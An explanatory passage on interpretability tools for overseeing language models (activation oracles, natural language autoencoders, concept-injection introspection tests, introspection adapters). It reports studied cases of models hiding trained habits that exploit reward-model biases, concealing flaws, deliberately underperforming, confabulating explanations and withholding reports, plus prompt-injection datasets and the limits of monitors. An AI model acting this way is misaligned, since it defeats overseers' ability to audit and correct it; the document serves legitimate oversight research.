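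In another test, the prompt asked for a very large prime number and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When Huang and colleagues asked the model whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever calculation. The decoders revealed the hint more often. "Yes" is an easy guess because the question mentions shortcuts, but some of the decoders' answers included the phrase "top-secret", which is very unlikely to have come from the question.

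The list of concepts lets an overseer partly check an answer. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses harmful requests. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder, "Is the assistant more concerned about the user or itself?", about half the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label mentioning legal contexts, and Huang and colleagues count this as independent support.

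This is rather weak support. The same label covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many prompts, including harmless ones. The question also offers only two options, and for a company's chatbot, "itself" easily suggests liability.

Their other example is better supported. Llama often gives 9.11 as larger than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30 percent of its answers about such comparisons. Date-related concepts were active over 90 percent of the time. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake, so both a label and an intervention support the explanation.

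### Trouble in everyday use

Researchers who tried the released Qwen 3 oracles on their own safety-related tasks found them hard to use. About half of 77 answers about the model's reasoning were so vague that they could not be wrong. When the model had to solve arithmetic problems without writing out its steps, the oracle kept predicting "10" and "12", even when the true answer was −8369.

They also built pairs of problems, one with all the information the model needed and one with only some of it. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. They then gave the oracle the activations for neutral phrases that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle's answer was the same for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. The oracle may have missed the difference, but the model may also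 have failed to detect that information was missing, in which case the activations would not have shown any sign of this.

The oracles did better at detecting steering. When the researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a reader of the output could.

A later group retrained the oracles to address these complaints. They used new questions about what the model is about to write in its own reasoning, choosing ones that are hard to answer from the text so far. They also fed in activations from several neighbouring layers and strengthened the injected activation. The answers became much less vague, but the group reported only marginal gains in capability.

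Their more useful finding may be about scoring. Asked whether a response was sycophantic (shaped to please the user), the original oracle nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 50 percent, no better than a coin toss. The group then compared the scores the oracle gave to the two possible answers:

s = score("Yes") − score("No").

A randomly chosen sycophantic response had a higher s than a randomly chosen honest one 83 percent of the time. The oracle had detected the difference, but its bias towards "No" hid it. This forced choice also made the results much less sensitive to wording. However, an overseer with a single transcript still has to decide how high s must be to count as a yes, and that takes labelled examples, which oracles were supposed to make unnecessary.

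Repeated sampling helps too. On Taboo, the group drew ten answers for each activation and trusted them only when at least eight agreed. About a fifth of the cases met that threshold, and in those the answer was right 94 percent of the time. But checking for agreement can't catch errors the oracle makes consistently, such as answering "12" to everything.

Using an oracle isn't always worth the effort. In an informal trial, Karvonen and colleagues used one to look for factual errors in Qwen's description of the film *Her*. The oracle flagged two of the three errors, but asking Qwen follow-up questions worked about as well.

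### How a question invites a guess

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of questions shifted their oracles' scores by about 10 points in either direction. One test examined cases where a model deliberately gives a poor answer for safety reasons. "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" are both about this behaviour, but only the second includes a possible reason.

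On one query in that test, about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation. It claimed that "C4YOURSELF is intentionally chosen by users to be 'sticky' in their minds", as though the query were about memorable brand names. The researchers had trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made such inventions more common, but asking why something happened assumes there was a reason, and a language model can always write one.

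The way oracles learn makes this worse. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer a, given an activation h and a question q, is

p(a | h, q) ∝ p(a | q) · p(h | a, q).

The first factor is how plausible the answer is from the question alone, and the second is how well the activation fits it. If the activation has no bearing on the question, the second factor is the same for every answer, so only the first affects the result. The decoder then minimises its training loss by answering with whatever is usual for that sort of question. If "yes" was correct for 70 percent of similar questions in training, a perfectly trained decoder would give "yes" a 70 percent probability on an activation that contains nothing relevant, and the answer would read exactly like one based on evidence. Rewording the question changes which training questions it resembles, and therefore changes the default answer.

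A question can also lead the oracle to make an inference that the target model never made. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose activations encode several details about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle asked for the user's nationality might infer it from those details, and its answer could be correct about the user but wrong as a description of what the target model had inferred.

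For these reasons, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a readout that brings up a subject unprompted. If an overseer asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the oracle has only two likely answers, and a plausible guess may be right. An unprompted description could mention thousands of other things, so if it mentions Russian, that is less likely to be a guess. The same reasoning favours the open question in the fine-tuning test, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The oracle brought up risky financial advice in response to activations from a joke about a barista, and the question can't have suggested that subject.

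## Natural language autoencoders: describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

When a verbalizer describes an activation unprompted, it has no question to guess from, but researchers also can't plant a right answer to score the description against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead score each description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reproduce it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English.

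### From an activation to text and back

Both halves of an NLA are altered copies of the target model. The verbalizer is a full copy. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a special token. The researchers rescale the activation to a fixed length α and replace that token's embedding with it. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set α high, so that the inserted vector is as long as a fairly large activation from the layer it came from. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it, though they haven't studied this carefully. Activation oracles instead scale the activation to the placeholder's length.

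The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. For Llama 3.3 70B, kitft, in *NLA Models*, lists a verbalizer of 71 billion parameters and a reconstructor of 47 billion. Once it has read the description, its own activation at the last token, g, goes through a learned affine map to give the reconstruction:

ĥ = Ag + b.

The map is needed because g isn't yet the same kind of vector as h. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that g is the state of a model that has just read a description, while h is the state of a model partway through the original text, and the two lie in different regions of the same space.

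### Scoring the reconstruction

Training adjusts both halves to make the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1. If the reconstruction also has length 1, an error of 0.2 means that the two vectors are about 26 degrees apart.

That number is hard to judge without knowing how well a trivial method would do. The simplest one ignores the activation and always guesses the average, h̄. Its error is

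B = average of ‖h − h̄‖²,

and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − L/B. Suppose the baseline error B is 0.8 and the reconstruction error L is 0.2. Then the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, so the description has removed three quarters of the error that guessing the average would leave.

For vectors of length 1, B equals 1 − ‖h̄‖², so it depends on how similar a model's activations are to one another. If they all point in roughly the same direction, the average is a good guess and B is small. With a B of 0.5, the same reconstruction error of 0.2 gives an FVE of only 0.6. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, an independent replication by ceselder, therefore warns against comparing FVE between models. The Claude results support this warning. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests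 of whether readouts contained information the researchers knew to be there.

### What the starting summaries leave behind

Training doesn't work if both halves start as plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer writes nonsense and the reconstructor can't learn anything from that.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary supervised training. They cut passages off at random points, save the target model's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary of each passage. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This training usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

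Opus 4.5 receives the passage but not the activation. The researchers prompt it to list the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting the next words, and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". The last item must describe the very end of the passage. The researchers admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They used mostly web-style text instead of chats, hoping that Opus would have less reason to speculate about an assistant's motives, but they did not study the biases carefully.

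So when a readout describes the model as expecting or suspecting something, that wording comes at least partly from one Claude model's guesses about how language models work. Later training may have kept the wording because it helps the reconstructor, or only because nothing removed it.

The format of the summaries survives. *Some observations about NLA explanations* examines readouts for 40,000 tokens from Gemma 3 12B. Nearly all those its author read have three parts: a label for the kind of document, a quotation with a comment, and a sentence about the current token. Deleting the third part damaged the reconstruction far more than deleting the first two together. A good FVE may therefore depend heavily on the sentence about the current token, and an overseer could have read that token in the transcript.

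Activations at whole words were also easier to rebuild than those at spaces and punctuation marks, probably because a word such as "rhythmic" already reveals much of what the model is processing. This is a small problem for auditors because the harder positions can hold useful information, as when the rabbit rhyme appeared at a line break.

The format of NLA readouts can also hinder an investigation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in which an agent uses differences between activations to work out what a model's fine-tuning was about. On the 1-to-5 scale, the agent averaged 2.67 with NLA readouts, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The highest score, 3.55, came from a method that combines patching, the logit lens and steering, and needs no trained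 translator. Many of the NLA readouts opened with a label such as "Blog-style article tone" and mentioned financial advice only in passing. The agent took the labels to be the main finding because they appeared in nearly every readout, while the advice appeared in only some.

### Training on reconstruction alone

After the summaries, the only target is the activation itself. The reconstructor's part is ordinary regression: it receives a description and adjusts its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer's part is harder, because it picks words one at a time, and there is no smooth way to trace the error back through those choices. The researchers use reinforcement learning instead, with the reward

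r(z) = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

where z is the description.

For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the errors in a group average 0.30, a description with an error of 0.22 becomes more likely and one with an error of 0.38 becomes less likely. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used eight descriptions for each of 256 activations per training step.

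This reward doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation's content. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while FVE kept rising. A second term therefore penalises the verbalizer for moving away from its starting point:

penalty = β · average of log[p(z | h) / p₀(z | h)].

Here p is the probability that the current verbalizer gives a description, p₀ is the same probability just after the supervised stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty (0.01 in Bazzani and Mossing's runs). The penalty keeps the readouts in fluent English, but it also ties them to the style and biases of the summaries.

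The Claude NLAs finished with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so progress slows sharply. In ceselder's replication, it started at 0.53 and reached 0.66 after 10 steps, 0.73 after 100 and 0.775 after 590. After the first 10 steps, each tenfold increase in training added 0.06 or 0.07.

A better reconstruction doesn't always mean a more useful readout. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that scores on their five tests rose with training, though one rose only from 83 to 86 percent. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 training steps, using tests modelled on auditing work. Every score improved over the first 100 steps. After that, some kept rising, including the score for recovering the secret word from Taboo models, but two fell while reconstruction was still improving. One of those two measured whether readouts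 named a plausible technique for a mathematics problem that Qwen had answered without written working, and the other measured whether they conveyed the period in which a book was written.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details that do little to rebuild the activation with details that do more. If so, developers can't use FVE to decide when to stop training. They need separate tests for the kinds of information they care about, and the best stopping point may differ from test to test.

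### An independent version with weaker results

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Chalnev with independently building a close relative, cycle-consistent activation oracles. The term "cycle consistency" comes from machine translation, where a sentence translated into French and back should come out about the same. Chalnev applied this to Qwen3-8B and began with supervised training on question-answering and text-prediction data instead of summaries.

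The descriptions were specific enough to tell activations apart. When the encoder rebuilt an activation from its description, the closest match among 1,000 candidates was the right one 96 percent of the time. But many descriptions were guesses about the surrounding text that matched its structure but not its details. For a problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description mentioned Sarah giving away marbles.

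Linear probes were more accurate than the descriptions on all six classification tasks. A probe identified the language of the text 99.5 percent of the time, while a judge reading the descriptions did no better than chance. Training on multilingual text raised the judge's accuracy to about 79 percent. The descriptions also never gave the exact answer to arithmetic problems with two-digit results, including multiplications, although a probe on the same activations identified the first digit every time, so the activations contained information that the decoder failed to put into words.

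Chalnev's system was a small, early attempt, so these numbers don't apply to the Claude NLAs. But they show that a description can pick out one activation from a thousand and still omit a simple fact that the activation contains. An overseer who already knows what to look for will often do better with a probe.

### The auditing game

NLAs should be most useful when the overseer doesn't know what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with an auditing game, in which an auditor investigates another team's model organism.

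The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. In the first stage of its special training, it read documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly score highly, from chocolate in recipes to not telling people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Its motive was, in effect, to get high scores from the reward model.

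The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about this game. Depending on the condition, it could talk to the target, search its training data, or use an SAE or an NLA. To win, the auditor had to establish in its final report that the target knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models, so finding the chocolate was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned against their own grades for 22 reports.

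According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA and no access to the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditing agent got the target model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's output across the response, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". These phrases appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

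In earlier research, auditors with SAEs won this game only when the SAE's training data included the invented documents, so the SAE may have worked as an indirect way of searching those documents. This time, both the NLA and the SAE learned from generic text. The SAE still found features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA helped the agent explain the habits but did not significantly increase the number of habits found.

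Searching the right data worked better than any of this. When the agent could search only the first-stage documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once, and an NLA added nothing. When it could search data from both stages, it mostly searched the later material, where it assumed the problem lay, and in that case the NLA helped.

One reason to be careful with the main result is that the researchers started the NLA from the altered model itself, as a developer auditing its own model would. The verbalizer had therefore learned the content of the Oxford documents before NLA training began, and it might mention them even when little in the activation points to them.

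The other reason is the choice of layer. This NLA was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but never the reward model, so they missed the motive. Yet the same researchers used that depth for their other tests on Claude, and roughly that depth for the NLAs they released for open models. An overseer with an unfamiliar model would have no earlier research to suggest a better layer.

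Giving the verbalizer activations from more layers may reduce this risk. Bazzani and Mossing found that, for six Taboo models, an NLA trained on layer 24 named the secret word more reliably when they fed it activations from earlier layers. They then trained a version that receives layers 8 to 35 together and rebuilds only layer 24. It did clearly better than the original on those six models, and about as well or better on their other tests.

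With a success rate of 12 to 15 percent, most audits failed. Ten independent audits at 13 percent each would have a 75 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But the overseer would then have ten reports, most of them wrong or incomplete, without the rubric the researchers used to identify the successful ones. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and says it interprets the results cautiously.

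### Too expensive to read everything

Training an NLA takes far more compute than training an oracle. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 576 chip-hours (a day and a half on two machines with eight H100s each) and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten chip-hours, but that model is less than a third of the size.

Using one also takes a lot of compute. At about 500 tokens per activation, a full reading of a 10,000-token transcript produces five million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical, and audits often involve longer transcripts. Reading every token while a model is in training is not feasible, so overseers have to choose which tokens to read without having seen the readouts.

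*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice by generating a readout for every token in thousands of short transcripts. This produced 4.7 million readouts from four open models. Two sets of transcripts involved prompt injection, where text in the model's input tries to give it a new task. The other two involved lying and the Taboo game. A judge model decided, from each readout alone, whether it was about the threat in question.

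In three of the four sets, between 1 and 30 percent of readouts were relevant. In these sets, tokens in the injected text were 13 to 66 times as likely to yield a relevant readout as other tokens in the user's message. The fourth set, Tensor Trust, had rates of 68 to 86 percent. Its prompts tell the model to guard an access code, and the judge often counted a readout about obeying that instruction as relevant even when there was no attack.

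The researchers then looked for a way to predict the relevant tokens with little compute. They tried 13 measurements from the target model's own computation, such as its uncertainty about the next word and the size of the activation. A simple classifier that used only a token's position in the conversation and whose turn it belonged to beat the best of these measurements in 12 of 14 comparisons, and it doesn't require running the target model.

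On one injection set, reading only the 5 percent of tokens this classifier chose was 99.5 percent as likely to give at least one relevant readout as reading every token. On Taboo, it was 96 percent as likely. With randomly chosen tokens, the figures were 76 and 59 percent. On Tensor Trust, any method of choosing tokens worked. On the lying transcripts, where the evidence is spread over the whole conversation, the classifier's figure was 81 percent.

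These results are encouraging but easy to overstate. The typical transcript in each set had between 74 and 264 tokens, so 5 percent of the tokens gives roughly four to 13 readouts. Nobody has tested the classifier on long agent transcripts, where saving compute matters most. The classifier also learned from labelled readouts for the same kind of threat, which an overseer facing an unknown problem wouldn't have. A relevant readout can also be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in claims that recur across several tokens, but when Torrielli and colleagues required three relevant readouts instead of one, the Taboo figure dropped from 96 to 57 percent.

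The formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply may be a useful place to look. They ranked above the input in most of the comparisons, and the phrases about reward models in the auditing game also appeared there. The target model computes the activations at these tokens before it writes its answer, so an overseer could in principle read them and step in first.

Another way to save money is to average activations. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer the mean of w neighbouring activations, so that one readout covers all of them. Unrelated content partly cancels out, shrinking to about 1/√w of its strength if it varies independently across tokens. A signal carried by only one token shrinks to 1/w of its strength, while a signal carried by every token keeps its full strength. With 16 tokens, the signal becomes four times weaker relative to the unrelated content in the first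 case and four times stronger in the second.

In tests, the Taboo word, which is concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn, became steadily harder to recover as the averaging window widened. Signs that Qwen had invented a fact became easier to find as the window widened, until it was longer than the invented passage. Averaging therefore suits a persistent state better than a momentary one, but an overseer may not know in advance which kind to expect.

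### Reading fine-tuned copies

Developers could avoid training a new NLA each time they changed the target model if the old one still worked. Torrielli and colleagues tested this on 12 Taboo models, made by fine-tuning each of the four open models to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". They used the original models' NLAs without changing them. The readouts named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of tokens, depending on the model.

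They named one of the other two secret words at no more than 2 percent of tokens. The secret word appeared in only three of 384 transcripts, and for part of each transcript the three copies of a model had read the same text. When the three Gemma copies were given the same question about a secret word, the readouts mentioned the moon for one copy, ships for another and snow for the third. A verbalizer that only recovered the input text could not have produced these differences. These verbalizers also could not have learned the words from the fine-tuning, as the one in the auditing game might have, because their weights came from the original models.

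However, the judge knew which word to look for. An overseer would have to notice that "moon" kept coming up among everything else in the readouts and work out that the model was hiding it.

How far a model can change before its NLA fails depends on both the model and the amount of training. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured FVE on fine-tuned copies of the same four models. For Qwen2.5-7B and the two Gemma models, light fine-tuning did little harm, and the Qwen Taboo models even scored slightly higher than the original. For Llama 3.3 70B, FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret word. Llama's readouts also named the word least often, at 14 percent, but were still informative. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. A developer could therefore probably keep using an NLA after small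 updates, but would have to train a new one after a major round of training.

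## Asking the model to explain itself

The easiest translator to obtain is the target model itself. It already writes fluent English, so an overseer can ask it what it is doing without any access to its activations. The overseer may ask a follow-up question once the model has finished, such as how it reached an answer, or the model may report on its own state while it works, with or without being asked. A more ambitious practice is to train the model to describe its own computations, using measurements of those computations as the right answers.

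### A correct method that the model didn't use

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92, while the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combined, they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

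That explanation describes a correct way to add the two numbers, but not the way Claude had just added them. Claude presumably learned to add because training rewarded it for predicting the right digits, and learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the 1. Ordinary training doesn't compare the explanation with the computation, so the two may not match. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that human text also contains many examples of introspection, which give a model a "playbook" for sounding introspective whether or not it is.

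Models can also leave out something that did affect their answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions, and balanced the set so that the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer about half the time. They asked Qwen whether its answer would change without the hint. Before any special training, it predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases.

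In one of Lindsey's experiments, Claude gave reasons for a choice it had never made. Lindsey asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for "bread" to the activations on the earlier sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as its own. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, which is some evidence that it had access to them, but it made up the reason it gave for having thought of bread.

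### Injecting a concept and asking about it

A researcher can't grade a report about an internal state without knowing what the state is. Lindsey's solution was *concept injection*, which means steering a model with the vector for a known concept while asking it about its own state. For a word c, the vector is

v_c = h(c) − average of h(w),

where h(c) is the activation just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about c", and the average runs over 100 other words w. Lindsey added a multiple of v_c at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing through the reply. The prompt explained that a researcher would inject a "thought" in half of the trials, and asked whether Claude detected one and what it was about.

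A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept. The order matters because steering a model towards bread makes it write about bread even if it hasn't detected the injection, and once it has written "bread" for no apparent reason, it could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. That figure is the highest from many combinations of layer and strength, with 50 trials each, so it may be partly due to chance. The production versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent.

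A "yes" from such a model is worth much more than a "no". Suppose that half of the trials contain an injection, that the model reports 20 percent of them, and that it never gives a false alarm. The chance that a "no" comes from a trial with an injection is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44.

Before asking, the overseer would have put it at 0.50, so the denial carries very little information.

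Lindsey tested some more mundane explanations. The vectors might simply push Claude towards saying yes, but they didn't do so on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Claude might also report a thought as an excuse to talk about bread. But when the prompt let it name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18 percent. These controls support Claude's claims to have detected a thought and identified it, but not the rest of its reply. For example, its description of one injection as "overly intense" may have been embellishment.

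Spontaneous reports were much rarer. When Lindsey asked Claude only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, an injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only two of 50 replies suggested that Claude had recognised the injection. An overseer who waits for a model to volunteer that something is odd would therefore miss nearly all such cases, at least with models of that generation.

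### What exactly the models detect

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, reproduced the effect in open models, again with no false alarms on the standard prompt, and traced where it comes from. A version of Gemma 3 27B that had only had its initial training on text reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. Another open model, OLMo, first became able to tell whether there was an injection after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Further experiments suggested that the contrast within each pair mattered, while the topic of the pairs made little difference.

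*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could often detect an injection but could not reliably identify the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". As with the schoolbook addition, the models seem to give a typical answer when they lack the information.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect injections specifically or just anything unusual. In Lindsey's design, every trial with an unusual internal state is also a trial with an injection, so a correct answer doesn't show which of the two the model detected. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model "You are obsessed with X". Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these as injections too. When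 the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues conclude only that this experiment doesn't establish that models can introspect, not that they can't. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain length would also detect injections, and nobody would call that self-knowledge. Zou, Sun and colleagues disagree about the definition in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026). They count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words.

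Zou and colleagues used a test that avoids free-form answers, which need a second model to grade them. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or nowhere, and the model had to give that token's label or answer "none". Three small open models picked the right token 44 to 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. These scores are probably too high, because they are for concepts that had worked well in earlier trials. False alarms depended heavily on the labels. In trials without an injection, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" 70 percent of the time when the labels were digits in order, but only 13 percent of the time when the same digits were shuffled. An overseer therefore can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured with one question format will hold for another.

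The dispute over the word "introspection" matters less to an overseer than the difference between detecting an anomaly and identifying its content. In the blackmail test, the overseer wants to know whether Claude suspects that the scenario is constructed. A suspicion that Claude formed by reading the prompt in the usual way may not be anomalous, in which case a mechanism that responds only to anomalies would not detect it.

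### Training a model to describe its own workings

Li, Guo and colleagues tried to make models' explanations match their computation by training models on answers produced with existing interpretability methods. They used three tasks. The first was the hint question above. The second was to predict the outcome of patching, for example whether the model's completion of "Paris is the capital of" changes, and to what, when a researcher inserts an activation from "Rome is the capital of". The third was to describe which texts activate a given SAE feature.

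Training raised the share of fully correct predictions from 9 to 83 percent on the hint task and from 5 to 64 percent on patching. A Llama model of the same size, trained to explain Qwen, reached only 58 and 54 percent. Li, Guo and colleagues take this gap as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals.

The results for SAE features complicate that reading, because they include close relatives of the target, which was Llama 3.1 8B.

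| Explainer | Match with reference descriptions of new features | Score on ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained copy of the target | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained | 77 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, with a pre-fitted map | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained patching | 40 | 43 |

(The last column measures how well a description predicts where in a text the activation's direction is active. A perfect score would be 100. The untrained score is the best of five attempts.)

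The earlier Llama 3 explains Llama 3.1 about as well as Llama 3.1 does, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations, and a model is most similar to itself. The 70-billion-parameter Llama also scored 34 on ordinary activations when the researchers first fitted a map between its activations and the target's, but only 13 without the map. On the hint and patching tasks, the only other model tested as an explainer came from a different family, so those results can't separate self-knowledge from similarity. Lindsey describes an older dispute of the same kind, in which one group found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, and another group later found no advantage beyond what similarity would produce.

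Training also helped less on ordinary activations, which are what an overseer has, than on features. On ordinary activations, the trained explainer scored 50, against 43 for untrained patching. Calling this self-explanation is also imprecise, because the target stays fixed while a copy of it learns to explain, so the explainer ends up as a different model. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and advise checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

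### Reporting what fine-tuning changed

A developer who has fine-tuned a model, or bought one that somebody else fine-tuned, may mainly want to know what is different about it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made thousands of fine-tuned versions Mᵢ of one base model, each with a known change yᵢ, such as a habit of bringing up basketball. They then trained a single adapter A, a small set of extra weights that they could attach to any version, to minimise

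L(A) = −average over i of log p(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A),

where q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" The same adapter has to work for every version, and the researchers tested it on versions it had never met, so the right answer had to come from the fine-tuned weights.

Each version showed its habit only when the user's message began with a secret code. Without the code, asking the model directly scored 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and asking 20 varied questions scored 1.4. With the adapter, the model scored 4.8. But an adapter trained to report hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa.

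In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the training to hundreds of models with several kinds of behaviour, and added a DPO stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden flaws and were further trained not to disclose them. An investigating agent with the adapter identified the flaw 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool and 44 percent for the best tool that reads model internals. The agent could submit ten guesses per model, which raises the success rate for every tool.

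They also tested the adapter on an open reconstruction of the model from the auditing game in the previous section. With the adapter, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 possible habits, up from two, but never its motive of scoring well with the reward model. The NLA helped more with finding the motive than with finding more habits. The target models and scoring differed, so these results don't show which method is better, but they are a reason to use both.

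The main weakness is false alarms. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33 percent of responses from two models that do underperform deliberately, but also in 16 percent of responses from AuditBench models. One report therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming, which would raise an overseer's estimate from, for example, 10 percent to about 19 percent. Shenoy and colleagues found that the false reports tend to describe behaviours from the adapter's own training set. Adding 100 harmless models to that set cut correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from about 41 to 26 percent, probably because the adapter learned to expect harmless answers. Activation oracles default to the usual answer in much the same way.

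Harmful changes from fine-tuning are often unintended. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on customer-support chats and accidentally weaken its refusals. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public site, measured how each had shifted on safety benchmarks, and trained adapters to report the shifts. The adapters worked to some extent on new models and new categories of harm, and usually did better when they received the changes in activations as a separate input. Because the labels come from benchmarks, the adapters learn only about problems that people already know how to measure.

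### When a model could tell but doesn't

A self-report can fail because the information never reaches the part of the model that writes the answer. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes Anthropic's J-space as a reportable part of the model's activity, found in a band of intermediate layers. If Claude's rough estimate of 36 + 59 lies outside J-space, Claude couldn't have described it no matter how the researchers phrased the question.

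Asking the model can also fail because the model isn't disposed to answer truthfully. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that is associated with refusing requests. Detection of injected concepts rose from 11 to 64 percent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7 percent. If the change had only made Gemma more likely to say yes, both rates would have risen by a similar amount. So in many of the original trials, Gemma's activations seem to have contained information about the injection even though it answered no. Zou and colleagues found that small groups of attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) influence whether a model reports an injection at all. Resetting these heads could suppress the report even when other heads still carried information about where the injection was.

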